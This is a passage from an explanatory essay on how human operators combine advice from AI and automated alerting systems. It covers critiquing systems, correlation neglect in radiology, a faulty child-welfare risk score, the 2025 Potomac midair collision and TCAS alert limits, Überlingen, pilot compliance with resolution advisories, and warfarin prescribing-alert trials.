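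Suppose the doctor in the three-condition example investigates as thoroughly as before and makes a judgement before receiving the AI's finding. The doctor then treats all 100 severe patients, 133 low-risk patients and 9 unsuitable ones, for a total value of about 407, compared with 364 for the doctor alone and 300 when the advice comes first. But investigating again takes 244 units of effort, which leaves 163, compared with 300 when the advice comes first. A doctor who knows that advice is coming therefore has a reason to rush the first judgement, and requiring one helps only if the operator puts real work into it.

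### Having the system criticise the operator's answer

A *critiquing system* leaves the task to the operator and comments when it detects a mistake. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested one with medical technologists who were identifying antibodies in blood samples. Across four cases, technologists with the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those with no decision support.

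The system's knowledge did not fully cover one of the cases. Technologists who used it still tended to do better on this case, but Guerlain and colleagues call the improvement only a trend. They suggest that people who have worked through a problem themselves have a basis for judging the computer's criticism. The experiment shows that critiquing can help, but not that it is better than recommending, because it did not include a system that gave its own answer first.

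Critiquing also works only if the software can follow the operator's reasoning. It can comment on each step of a laboratory analysis done on a computer, but it has little to critique when a doctor enters only a final diagnosis. The operator may also take a lack of criticism as approval, which would bring back errors of omission in cases the system's knowledge doesn't cover.

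## Combining advice with what only the operator can see

The classic argument for leaving the decision with a person, even one who sometimes accepts wrong advice, is a case the American psychologist Paul Meehl described in 1954. A formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows the person has just broken a leg. The observer should disregard the formula, however accurate it usually is, because it takes no account of broken legs.

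The broken leg is *operator-only information*, a fact that the operator can observe but the advisor cannot. When the advisor is an AI system that reads only X-rays, a patient's persistent cough is operator-only information.

### What the broken-leg argument assumes

The broken-leg case supports leaving authority with the operator only if the operator has relevant information that the advisor lacks, recognises when it matters and gives it the right weight. These conditions are easy to meet when the information is a broken leg. The observer may also know that the person has a slight cold or had a tiring day. The formula lacks those facts too, but they rarely justify overriding it.

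Suppose the formula gives each of 1,000 people a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, and 900 of them go. Ten of the 100 who stay at home have broken legs. An observer who overrides the formula for only those ten raises correct predictions from 900 to 910. Now suppose the observer also overrides it for 30 people who have had a cold or a tiring day, but who are as likely to go as anyone else without a broken leg. About 27 of them go and 3 stay at home, so correct predictions fall from 910 to 886. About a dozen of these unnecessary overrides would cancel the benefit of the ten good ones.

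Meehl accepted the exception but thought that formulas generally predicted better than people. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, this conclusion has stood up well. Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites an analysis of 136 studies in which informal judgement beat a formula no more than 5 percent of the time. However, these studies mainly compared people with formulas, and a person who can see a formula's prediction and overrule it might do better than either alone.

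### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an operator who has useful extra information must combine it with the advice. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and the doctor's observation and the AI's alert each have a likelihood ratio of 6. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by both ratios, and they become

(1/9) × 6 × 6 = 4

which is 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. But if the doctor and the AI are both responding to the same shadow on an X-ray, the alert adds nothing to what the doctor already knows. The correct odds are then

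(1/9) × 6 = 6/9

or a probability of 40 percent. A doctor who would treat at any probability above 50 percent would not treat this patient without the AI. After counting the shadow twice, the doctor treats, and 60 of every 100 such patients do not have the disease.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. The second likelihood ratio should measure how much more likely the alert is with the disease than without it, *given what the doctor has already seen*. If that ratio is 2, the probability is 57 percent. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*, an easy mistake because an alert looks the same whether or not it contains anything new.

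Agreement between independent sources can be very strong evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them flags a patient, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent, but if both do, it is 83.1 percent. If both flags came from the same evidence, the probability would still be 6.5 percent.

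### When overlap makes advice harmful

Amin and colleagues also work out when correlation neglect makes an operator worse off with advice than without it. In their model, the operator and the AI each see some of a large pool of small cues and use them to estimate a quantity, such as the severity of an illness. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the operator already has. The operator knows how accurate each estimate is but combines them as if they had no cues in common.

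The model measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so more cues mean higher precision. If the precision is p for what everyone knows beforehand, h for the operator's evidence and a for the AI's, the operator's average squared error is 1/(p + h) without advice. With advice, it is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The first term is the error the operator would have if the evidence did not overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

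The table applies the model to a case where p and h are both 1 and the operator already has two-thirds of the AI's cues. Lower numbers are better.

| Precision of the AI | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator with advice, ignoring overlap | Operator with advice, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

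In the top row, the AI has little to add, and the operator loses more by double counting than they gain from the new cues. Amin and colleagues call this *impairment*. In the middle row, the operator with advice does better than either the operator or the AI alone, which Amin and colleagues call *complementarity*. In the bottom row, the AI alone does better than an operator who ignores the overlap. The boundaries between these regions are at AI precisions of about 0.67 and 1.11.

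Even a weak AI helps when overlap is below 50 percent. In this example, the operator with advice is never the best of the three when overlap exceeds 75 percent. An operator who allows for the overlap always gains from advice in this model, because the model treats the operator's own evidence as fixed, ignoring any tendency to investigate less.

The harm from impairment is modest here. Advice raises the operator's error by at most about 2 percent at two-thirds overlap and about 7 percent at 85 percent overlap. The benefit that the operator fails to get is usually larger than this harm.

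The model also implies that improving the AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap between its cues and the operator's. An AI that extracts more cues from the same records picks up shared and new cues in roughly the same proportions as before. Reducing the overlap requires giving the AI different inputs or training it to predict what people miss.

According to Amin and colleagues, a sufficiently accurate AI will eventually do better alone unless people learn to combine evidence properly. This conclusion applies poorly to cases like the broken leg, because the model builds each estimate from many small cues, whereas a broken leg outweighs everything in the formula.

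### Radiologists with patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports an experiment that tested the value of operator-only information and how well doctors combine it with advice. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray, and the radiologists knew this.

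Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical combination of a typical radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. But showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it moved their estimates closer to the AI's. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by a modest 4 percent.

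Agarwal and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing radiologists' estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. In the best-fitting model, radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it too little weight. The weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own estimate, where 1 would be full weight for each.

One might expect these mistakes to cancel out, because double counting gives the AI too much influence and underweighting gives it too little. Applying the weights to the odds example shows why they do not. The odds become

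(6/9)^0.88 × 6^0.26 ≈ 1.12

or a probability of 53 percent. That is too high if the AI and the doctor are responding to the same shadow, when the answer should be 40 percent, and too low if their evidence is independent, when it should be 80 percent.

Ignoring overlap can also lead a radiologist to change an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and the AI usually gives a probability of 40 percent when it detects a certain kind of shadow. A radiologist sees such a shadow, but the AI gives only 20 percent. This shadow is probably less worrying than most, so the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the AI as a separate source will compare 20 percent with the 10 percent base rate and raise it.

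The experiment's results fit this account. In about 25 percent of assessments, treating the AI as independent implied a change in the right direction and no larger than warranted. In these cases, the AI brought radiologists' estimates 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In about 52 percent, the implied change was in the right direction but too large, and estimates ended up 3.2 points further away. In the remaining 22.5 percent, it was in the wrong direction, and estimates ended up 4.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost cancel.

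The AI helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. The system dates from 2019, and newer ones may be more accurate, but if they use the same X-rays, they would still rely on much of the same evidence as the radiologist.

### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania showed how operators respond when an advisory system's scores are wrong for reasons unrelated to the operators' judgement. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score a child's future risk from 1 to 20. If the score for risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

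The county later discovered that the tool had been reading certain records as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

The tool changed which calls staff investigated. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls that the correct score would have labeled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

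But staff did not simply follow the score on the screen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of the calls whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated calls.

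Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls with a mandatory label, and 57 percent of those given the label wrongly. Below the highest scores, staff showed little sign of noticing overestimates. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, but it does not explain the pattern at lower scores, where staff needed no approval.

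De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they could hear the caller, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The researchers could not test these explanations because the fault was an accident, not part of an experiment.

### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether staff departed from wrong scores, while Agarwal and colleagues examined whether advice improved accuracy overall. The radiologists also resisted advice, both good and bad, giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight.

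The difference probably depends more on the type of error than on access to the original data or experience of working without the tool. Those two factors cannot fully explain it, because the radiologists had both. When the Pennsylvania tool read a family's record as zero, staff could open the record and see the correct entry, so the tool's mistakes had little to do with theirs. In radiology, an image that is unclear to the AI is often unclear to the radiologist too, and looking at it again does not provide new evidence.

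The child-welfare study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faults in a system's data when they can see the correct data, but much weaker evidence that they can catch errors in a tool that works as intended. Such a tool would still make mistakes when the records themselves were misleading, and the caller might then be the only source of contrary information.

### When the operator does not know how good the advice is

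Radiologists in the experiment received statistics on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output. Many operators know much less. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such an operator can be sure of gaining from advice. In their basic model, the operator makes a numerical forecast and can compare past forecasts with the AI's, but does not know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of 100 experiments, but must run them to find out whether the predictions were right.

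An operator who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, the operator may not know whether to raise or lower their own estimate. If the AI's forecast is higher than expected, the truth may be higher than the operator thinks. But if the AI tends to make the same mistakes as the operator, the high forecast may instead be a sign that both of their estimates are too high.

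Byun and Wilder prove that a rule for using the advice can guarantee a lower average squared error than the operator's own forecast if and only if

c < δ(1 − ρ²)

Here δ is the lowest value the operator considers possible for the covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and c is the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the operator's. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. ρ is the correlation between the operator's forecast and the truth, so ρ² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the operator's forecast already explains.

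If the AI's forecast tends to be too low when the operator's is too high, c is negative and any minimum level of accuracy in the AI is enough. If the AI and the operator tend to make the same errors, the condition is stricter, especially for skilled operators. c must be less than half of δ when the operator's forecast explains half of the variation, and less than a tenth of δ when it explains 90 percent. If the condition isn't met, the operator has no guarantee of a benefit, but the advice won't necessarily do harm.

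To see which case is typical, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors were positively correlated in both datasets, at 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure may be misleading because the human forecasts in that dataset had an average squared error of 0.514, whereas always answering 50 percent would score 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. Something unusual in the data may have produced large errors that the humans and models shared.

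Byun and Wilder then tried prompts designed to make the model think differently from people. Only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning on the social science experiments, made the correlation negative, moving it from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly lower error than before, 0.0049 instead of 0.0051. A less accurate advisor can thus be more useful if its mistakes differ from the operator's.

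Organisations with records of outcomes can measure directly how much an AI could add to people's decisions. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate the best result an ideal decision-maker could achieve from people's decisions alone, then from those decisions plus the AI's predictions. The difference is the most the AI could add. In their experiment with online participants, people improved more with an AI that scored higher on this measure. A hospital choosing between two systems could therefore compare what each could add to its doctors' judgements, as well as how accurate each is alone.

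### Keeping the two judgements separate

An organisation can also avoid asking operators to combine evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, decides between them.

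Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos, false news and other tasks. Independent judgements gave more accurate results in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of about 4.5 points.

The advantage came from how each arrangement handled disagreements between the person and the AI. The two agreed in about 66 of 100 typical cases, and the table shows what happened in the rest.

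| Disagreements | Number of cases | Correct when the person receives advice | Correct when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | About 17 | 21 |

People who received advice mostly kept their original answer, whether or not the AI was right. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in only 34 percent of cases. A second person, with no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's answer in 71 percent of such cases. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received advice. The second person was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases.

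Some of the gain may come from adding another person. The arrangement needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the comparison group had only one person per case. A fairer test would also give advised operators a colleague to consult when they disagreed with the AI. The researchers only simulated the arrangement, by combining judgements that people had already made without advice. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all three on a task where people alone were barely better than chance.

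The arrangement also works less well when the operator has information that others lack. In these datasets, both people could judge from the same material. In a hospital, the first doctor may have examined the patient, while the second sees only the record. If the first disagrees with the AI because of something they noticed at the bedside, the second will probably side with the AI unless the first can pass on what they noticed. If the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake, they agree and nobody checks the case.

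Agarwal and colleagues consider another way to keep the judgements separate, by sending each X-ray either to the AI or to a radiologist. In their experiment, radiologists with AI assistance rarely outperformed both the AI alone and radiologists alone, so the best policy seldom gave a radiologist the AI's estimate. If a missed diagnosis was considered harmful enough, the policy involved a radiologist in 51 percent of cases, mostly without AI assistance, and left the rest to the AI.

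Under that policy, the AI's estimate alone determines who decides. This works well on average, but an AI that reads only X-rays can give a confident estimate for a patient whose history would have changed a radiologist's mind. Similarly, a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema gives the same confident prediction when the person has a broken leg. To catch such cases, someone who knows the patient's history would have to be able to take the case back from the AI.

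## When a correct alert does not produce the right action in time

An operator can receive an accurate alert, want to act on it and still fail to prevent the harm. The alert may contain no instruction, it may come too late, or the operator may have learned to wait for a stronger one. All three problems occurred on 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport. The jet's collision avoidance system and the control tower's conflict alert had both detected the danger. In the formula for averted harm, these problems reduced t, the chance that the response is right and in time.

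### The last two minutes before the Washington collision

The jet was approaching from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, which meant circling over the river to line up. The helicopter was flying down the river on a route that passed beneath that approach. Even at the route's 200-foot ceiling, a helicopter over the eastern bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The times in the table come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

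| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and takes responsibility for avoiding it |
| 26 | The controller's conflict alert begins |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew has the jet in sight |
| 19 | "Traffic, traffic" sounds in the jet, which is at 448 feet and about 1 nautical mile from the helicopter |
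| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch and blocks most of the instruction |
| 15 | The instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and again offers to avoid it. The controller agrees |
| 6 | The instructor pilot asks the other pilot to "kinda come left" |
| 1 | The jet's crew reacts with alarm and pulls back on the controls |

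The voice in the jet came from TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry. It gives two levels of alert. A *traffic advisory* warns that another aircraft is close and marks it on a display. A *resolution advisory* commands a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or descent. Under the airline's manual, pilots were to obey a resolution advisory promptly. If they received only a traffic advisory, they were to look for the other aircraft and not manoeuvre.

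The spoken alert did not include a direction, so a pilot had to find the helicopter on the display before searching outside. The captain was turning the jet onto its final approach while the first officer monitored the turn, the descent and another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The NTSB concluded that even a prompt search would probably have failed. For 9 seconds after the alert, the helicopter's lights blended into the city lights behind it, leaving about 10 seconds to see it, recognise the danger and manoeuvre.

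Investigators had two other crews from the same airline fly the approach in a simulator and search for five seconds when the alert sounded. During the search, one captain found that the aircraft was too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated the workload 7 out of 10, which they considered intolerable, even though the simulator lacked the gusting wind of the accident night.

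The radio may also have reassured the jet's crew. They could not hear the helicopter, but they could have heard the controller ask about their jet and then give the helicopter approval to keep clear of it. The cockpit recording does not show whether they noticed.

### A question in place of a safety alert

The controller had more freedom to act than the jet's crew. Under FAA rules, a controller who sees two aircraft dangerously close should immediately issue a safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and, where feasible, telling the pilot to turn, climb or descend "immediately". The controller's question to the helicopter contained neither a position nor an instruction, and the jet received no warning.

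Homendy attributes the controller's decision to ask a question partly to workload. The controller was responsible for 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision, and asking a question takes less thought than working out a position and a manoeuvre. The helicopter crew had also reported the jet in sight earlier, so the controller expected them to avoid it.

The helicopter crew's answer that they had the jet in sight was weak evidence that they would avoid it. Crews in the area routinely asked to keep their own distance from other traffic, and the NTSB found it likely that the instructor pilot sometimes did so before identifying the aircraft. Five airplanes were approaching in the dark when the controller first mentioned the jet, and a crew watching the wrong one would have answered just as confidently.

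A safety alert could still have worked, because 20 seconds remained when the controller spoke. If a full safety alert takes 5 seconds to say and the pilots take another 5 to respond, the aircraft have about 10 seconds to move apart. According to a finding in Homendy's testimony, either crew could have used such an alert to avert the collision. But the conflict alert did not help the controller choose a manoeuvre, and it sounded the same as the many nuisance alerts controllers hear.

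### Why the jet's crew received no command

TCAS withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, so at 448 feet a crew that followed the manual would have been waiting for a command that TCAS would not give. The display in this type of jet shows "TA ONLY" in yellow when the system is in this mode, but when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what height the commands stop, only one knew.

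The voice alert also stops below 400 feet, leaving only a yellow warning on the screen. At the jet's rate of descent, a traffic advisory issued about six seconds later would have been silent.

Designers set these limits to prevent nuisance alerts. When they developed the system, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger commands in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits.

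For the investigation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment. It counted a near collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing TCAS to issue commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65 percent. The simulated crew had no better sensors and no earlier warning, so the reduction came from the commands alone.

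ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS on airliners, reduced the risk by more than 90 percent with the same lower limit. With its existing limit, it would have given the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier but no resolution advisory, according to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The simulation cannot show how much those 8 seconds would have helped, because the simulated pilots never manoeuvre on a traffic advisory. They also obey every resolution advisory, starting within 5 seconds.

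Lower limits could trigger commands in some encounters that would otherwise end safely, an effect that a simulation of one accident cannot measure. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 include 4,067 occasions when an airplane came within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on one of the two routes involved, and almost all of them ended safely. IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises pilots to abandon a landing if a resolution advisory requires a climb, and each abandoned landing returns another aircraft to crowded airspace. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could lower the limits safely before requiring the change.

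### Earlier alerts with a direction

The NTSB also simulated a display that receives ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Since 2020, the FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast (ADS-B Out) but not to carry equipment that receives the broadcasts (ADS-B In). The helicopter was not broadcasting, but a suitably equipped jet could still have received the helicopter's position because ground stations rebroadcast what radar detects.

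With such a display, the jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision. A second alert, 35 seconds before the collision, would have reported the helicopter two miles ahead. A pilot could have looked in the right direction without first checking a screen. The first alert would also have come before the busiest part of the approach. In the simulator, one captain rated the workload 3 out of 10 while circling and 5 after turning onto the final approach.

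These alerts would have come earlier and supplied the missing direction, but they contain no instruction either. FAA guidance says pilots should not use an ADS-B display to depart from a controller's clearance. The crew could have searched for longer or questioned the controller. The NTSB says only that better information could have enabled them to act sooner.

The helicopter's crew already had something similar. Their tablets could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, giving the jet's direction, distance and height. But the tablets were probably strapped to the crew's thighs, and their helmets could not receive sound from them. Other Army pilots said that flying low at night was too demanding for a crew to watch the screen. The crew could therefore have missed an alert even if a tablet had displayed it.

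### What has changed since the collision

The quickest change removed the hazard instead of improving the alerts. In March 2025, the FAA deleted the section of helicopter route where the collision happened. Besides graded conflict alerts for controllers, the NTSB's final report, which contains 50 recommendations, calls for several changes to the alerts that pilots receive:

- Traffic advisories should include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it is climbing or descending.
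- Aircraft that must broadcast ADS-B should also receive it, with alerts that the crew can hear. This should apply to military aircraft too.
- Airliners should replace TCAS with ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, and helicopters in the busiest airspace should carry a version designed for them.

Congress has moved slowly on these proposals. A Senate bill requiring ADS-B In failed in the House by one vote in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House later passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The NTSB had objected that an early version of the House bill set up committees and studies instead of requiring the action the agency had recommended. After amendments, the NTSB said the bill's required steps would address its recommendations once completed.

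On 17 November 2026, two leading senators announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Lawmakers still had to settle the terms for military aircraft and pass the bill (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*, 2026). The Senate's earlier version gave operators until the end of 2031 to install the equipment (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026).

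New collision avoidance systems may take longer to enter service. The industry completed the technical standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but no airliner was using the system when the NTSB finished its report. The helicopter version did not yet have a final standard.

### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

The crew of a Russian Tupolev airliner received two conflicting commands over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, whereas the jet's crew at Washington had received none. The Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller repeated his order, and the Tupolev's crew obeyed it. Both aircraft descended and collided near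 the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

At Überlingen, the controller did not know about the onboard commands, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only seconds before the impact. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, notes that controllers generally do not know what manoeuvre a crew's system is commanding.

The systems on two aircraft coordinate their commands so that one climbs while the other descends. A crew that does the opposite therefore also defeats the other crew's correct response. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height, and any that climbs or descends does so at 1,500 feet per minute for 20 seconds.

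| Aircraft commanded to climb | Aircraft commanded to descend | Vertical gap after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,000 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 500 feet |
| Descends | Descends | None |

Ignoring the command halves the gap, and reversing it removes the gap. A doctor who overrides a drug alert does not make another doctor's correct decision dangerous in this way.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in its 2004 report that the rules on conflicts between a controller's instruction and an onboard advisory were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated obeying the controller as a more important protection than the onboard system. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization explicitly required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

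The manual at the airline involved in the Washington collision contains the same rule, with an exception if obeying would endanger the flight. IATA's guidance adds that crews must immediately tell the controller about any advisory that requires them to depart from their clearance. Once told, the controller should stop directing the aircraft until the conflict is over. The rule makes sense because the two onboard systems exchange information directly, whereas the controller sees radar positions several seconds old and must relay any decision by voice. But the rule settles disagreements only when the system issues a command, so it could not help a crew below 900 feet.

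### How often pilots follow the commands

Radar evidence suggests that the rule has not made correct responses routine. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used a year of recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering nine million flight hours, to check whether aircraft moved as their resolution advisories required. *What's Going On Up There?*, their summary of the study, reports that pilots followed only 38 percent of advisories. In 58 percent of cases, they did not follow the command or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share flown the opposite way at 34 percent.

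Short advisories explain part of this. TCAS allows a crew 5 seconds to begin responding, and OPSGROUP notes that many of the incorrectly flown advisories lasted less than 8 seconds. A pilot who took the full 5 seconds would have had under 3 seconds to reach the required rate of climb or descent. Crews did markedly better 12 seconds after an advisory began, but they still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. But for commands to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30 percent, regardless of how long the commands lasted, and that about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed.

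Pilots' own accounts are much more favourable. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots said that crews had not followed 15 percent of advisories and had responded the opposite way to 6 percent. They may have forgotten some failures or not realised that their response was too weak. The definition of compliance also makes a large difference, because a strict measure can count a brief lapse as a failure. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration but complied fully in only 68 percent of test runs.

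These results give less reason to expect a 90 percent reduction in risk from ACAS Xa with lower limits. If only 38 percent of crews followed the command and the others gained nothing from it, the reduction would be about 34 percent. This estimate probably understates the benefit to crews who respond a little late or too weakly, but it leaves out the harm from crews who go the wrong way. EUROCONTROL cautions that its study was not designed to measure directly how much incorrect responses reduce safety.

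The radar study did not examine why crews failed to comply. In the survey, the most common reason, given for 45 percent of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Some of these decisions were probably sensible. The NTSB notes that TCAS often issues commands when pilots are safely keeping their distance by sight, because its logic does not account for the closer spacing this allows. But the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the command, and the helicopter crew at Washington had also reported an aircraft in sight.

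Practice seems to help pilots respond to alerts. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots whose simulator training included unannounced resolution advisories tended to respond better to real ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because airlines that train this way may also train better in other respects. Pritchett and Fleming also found training effective, whereas changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

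### When a junior pilot only hints at the danger

On the cockpit recording from Überlingen, the Tupolev's copilot points out that the system is commanding a climb, and a senior pilot replies that the controller is guiding them down. The copilot did not urge the others to follow the system's command.

A first officer gave a similarly mild warning on 13 January 1982, during a snowy take-off from the same Washington airport. Ice had blocked sensors in the engines of an Air Florida Boeing 737, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer said several times that something was not right. The captain disagreed, and the first officer briefly conceded that the readings might be correct. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, and 78 people died. The NTSB's 1982 report cited several causes, including the captain's failure to abandon the take-off when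 the first officer drew attention to the readings. It also suggested that a more assertive first officer might have prompted the captain to act.

Linguists call this softening of a request or warning *mitigation*. Linde analysed cockpit conversations from accidents and simulator flights in *The quantitative study of communicative success* (1988). Crew members softened their speech more when addressing a superior, and captains were less likely to take up softened suggestions. The wording may not fully explain the captains' response, since people also soften suggestions they are unsure about, and some of those deserve to be rejected.

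In *Error-Challenging Strategies*, Fischer and Orasanu (2000) gave captains and first officers the same imagined situations. Captains tended to choose commands and first officers hints. Both groups thought that saying the crew needed to do something was more effective than simply ordering it. These were judgements about imagined conversations, so they are weaker evidence of what works in an emergency.

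A first officer can express doubt about the danger and still say clearly what the crew should do. On the Air Florida flight, the first officer could have said that the gauges might be wrong and that the crew should stop. Stopping early in a take-off usually causes only a delay, so the request would have been reasonable even if the first officer thought the engines were probably fine.

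## Giving the advisor power to block or to act

A system that can block an action or carry one out does not depend on the operator to heed its advice. But the operator also has less chance to reject bad advice, so the system's mistakes affect the patient or the aircraft more directly.

### Two trials of prescribing alerts

Two randomised trials that began in Philadelphia in August 2006 show how much difference a block can make. Both concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with certain other drugs.

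In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Half the clinicians got the prescribing software's standard alert, which needed no response. The others got a custom alert that required a response but still let them proceed.

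*Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the other trial, which tested a "nearly hard stop" on combining warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the comparison group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who had prescribed both drugs, which was the hospital's usual practice.

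In both trials, the desired response was not to reorder the drug that had triggered the alert.

| | Painkiller trial | Antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Required a response, but the clinician could proceed | Blocked the order, with two ways round |
| Comparison | Standard alert that needed no response | Telephone call from a pharmacist |
| Clinicians | 1,963 | 1,971 |
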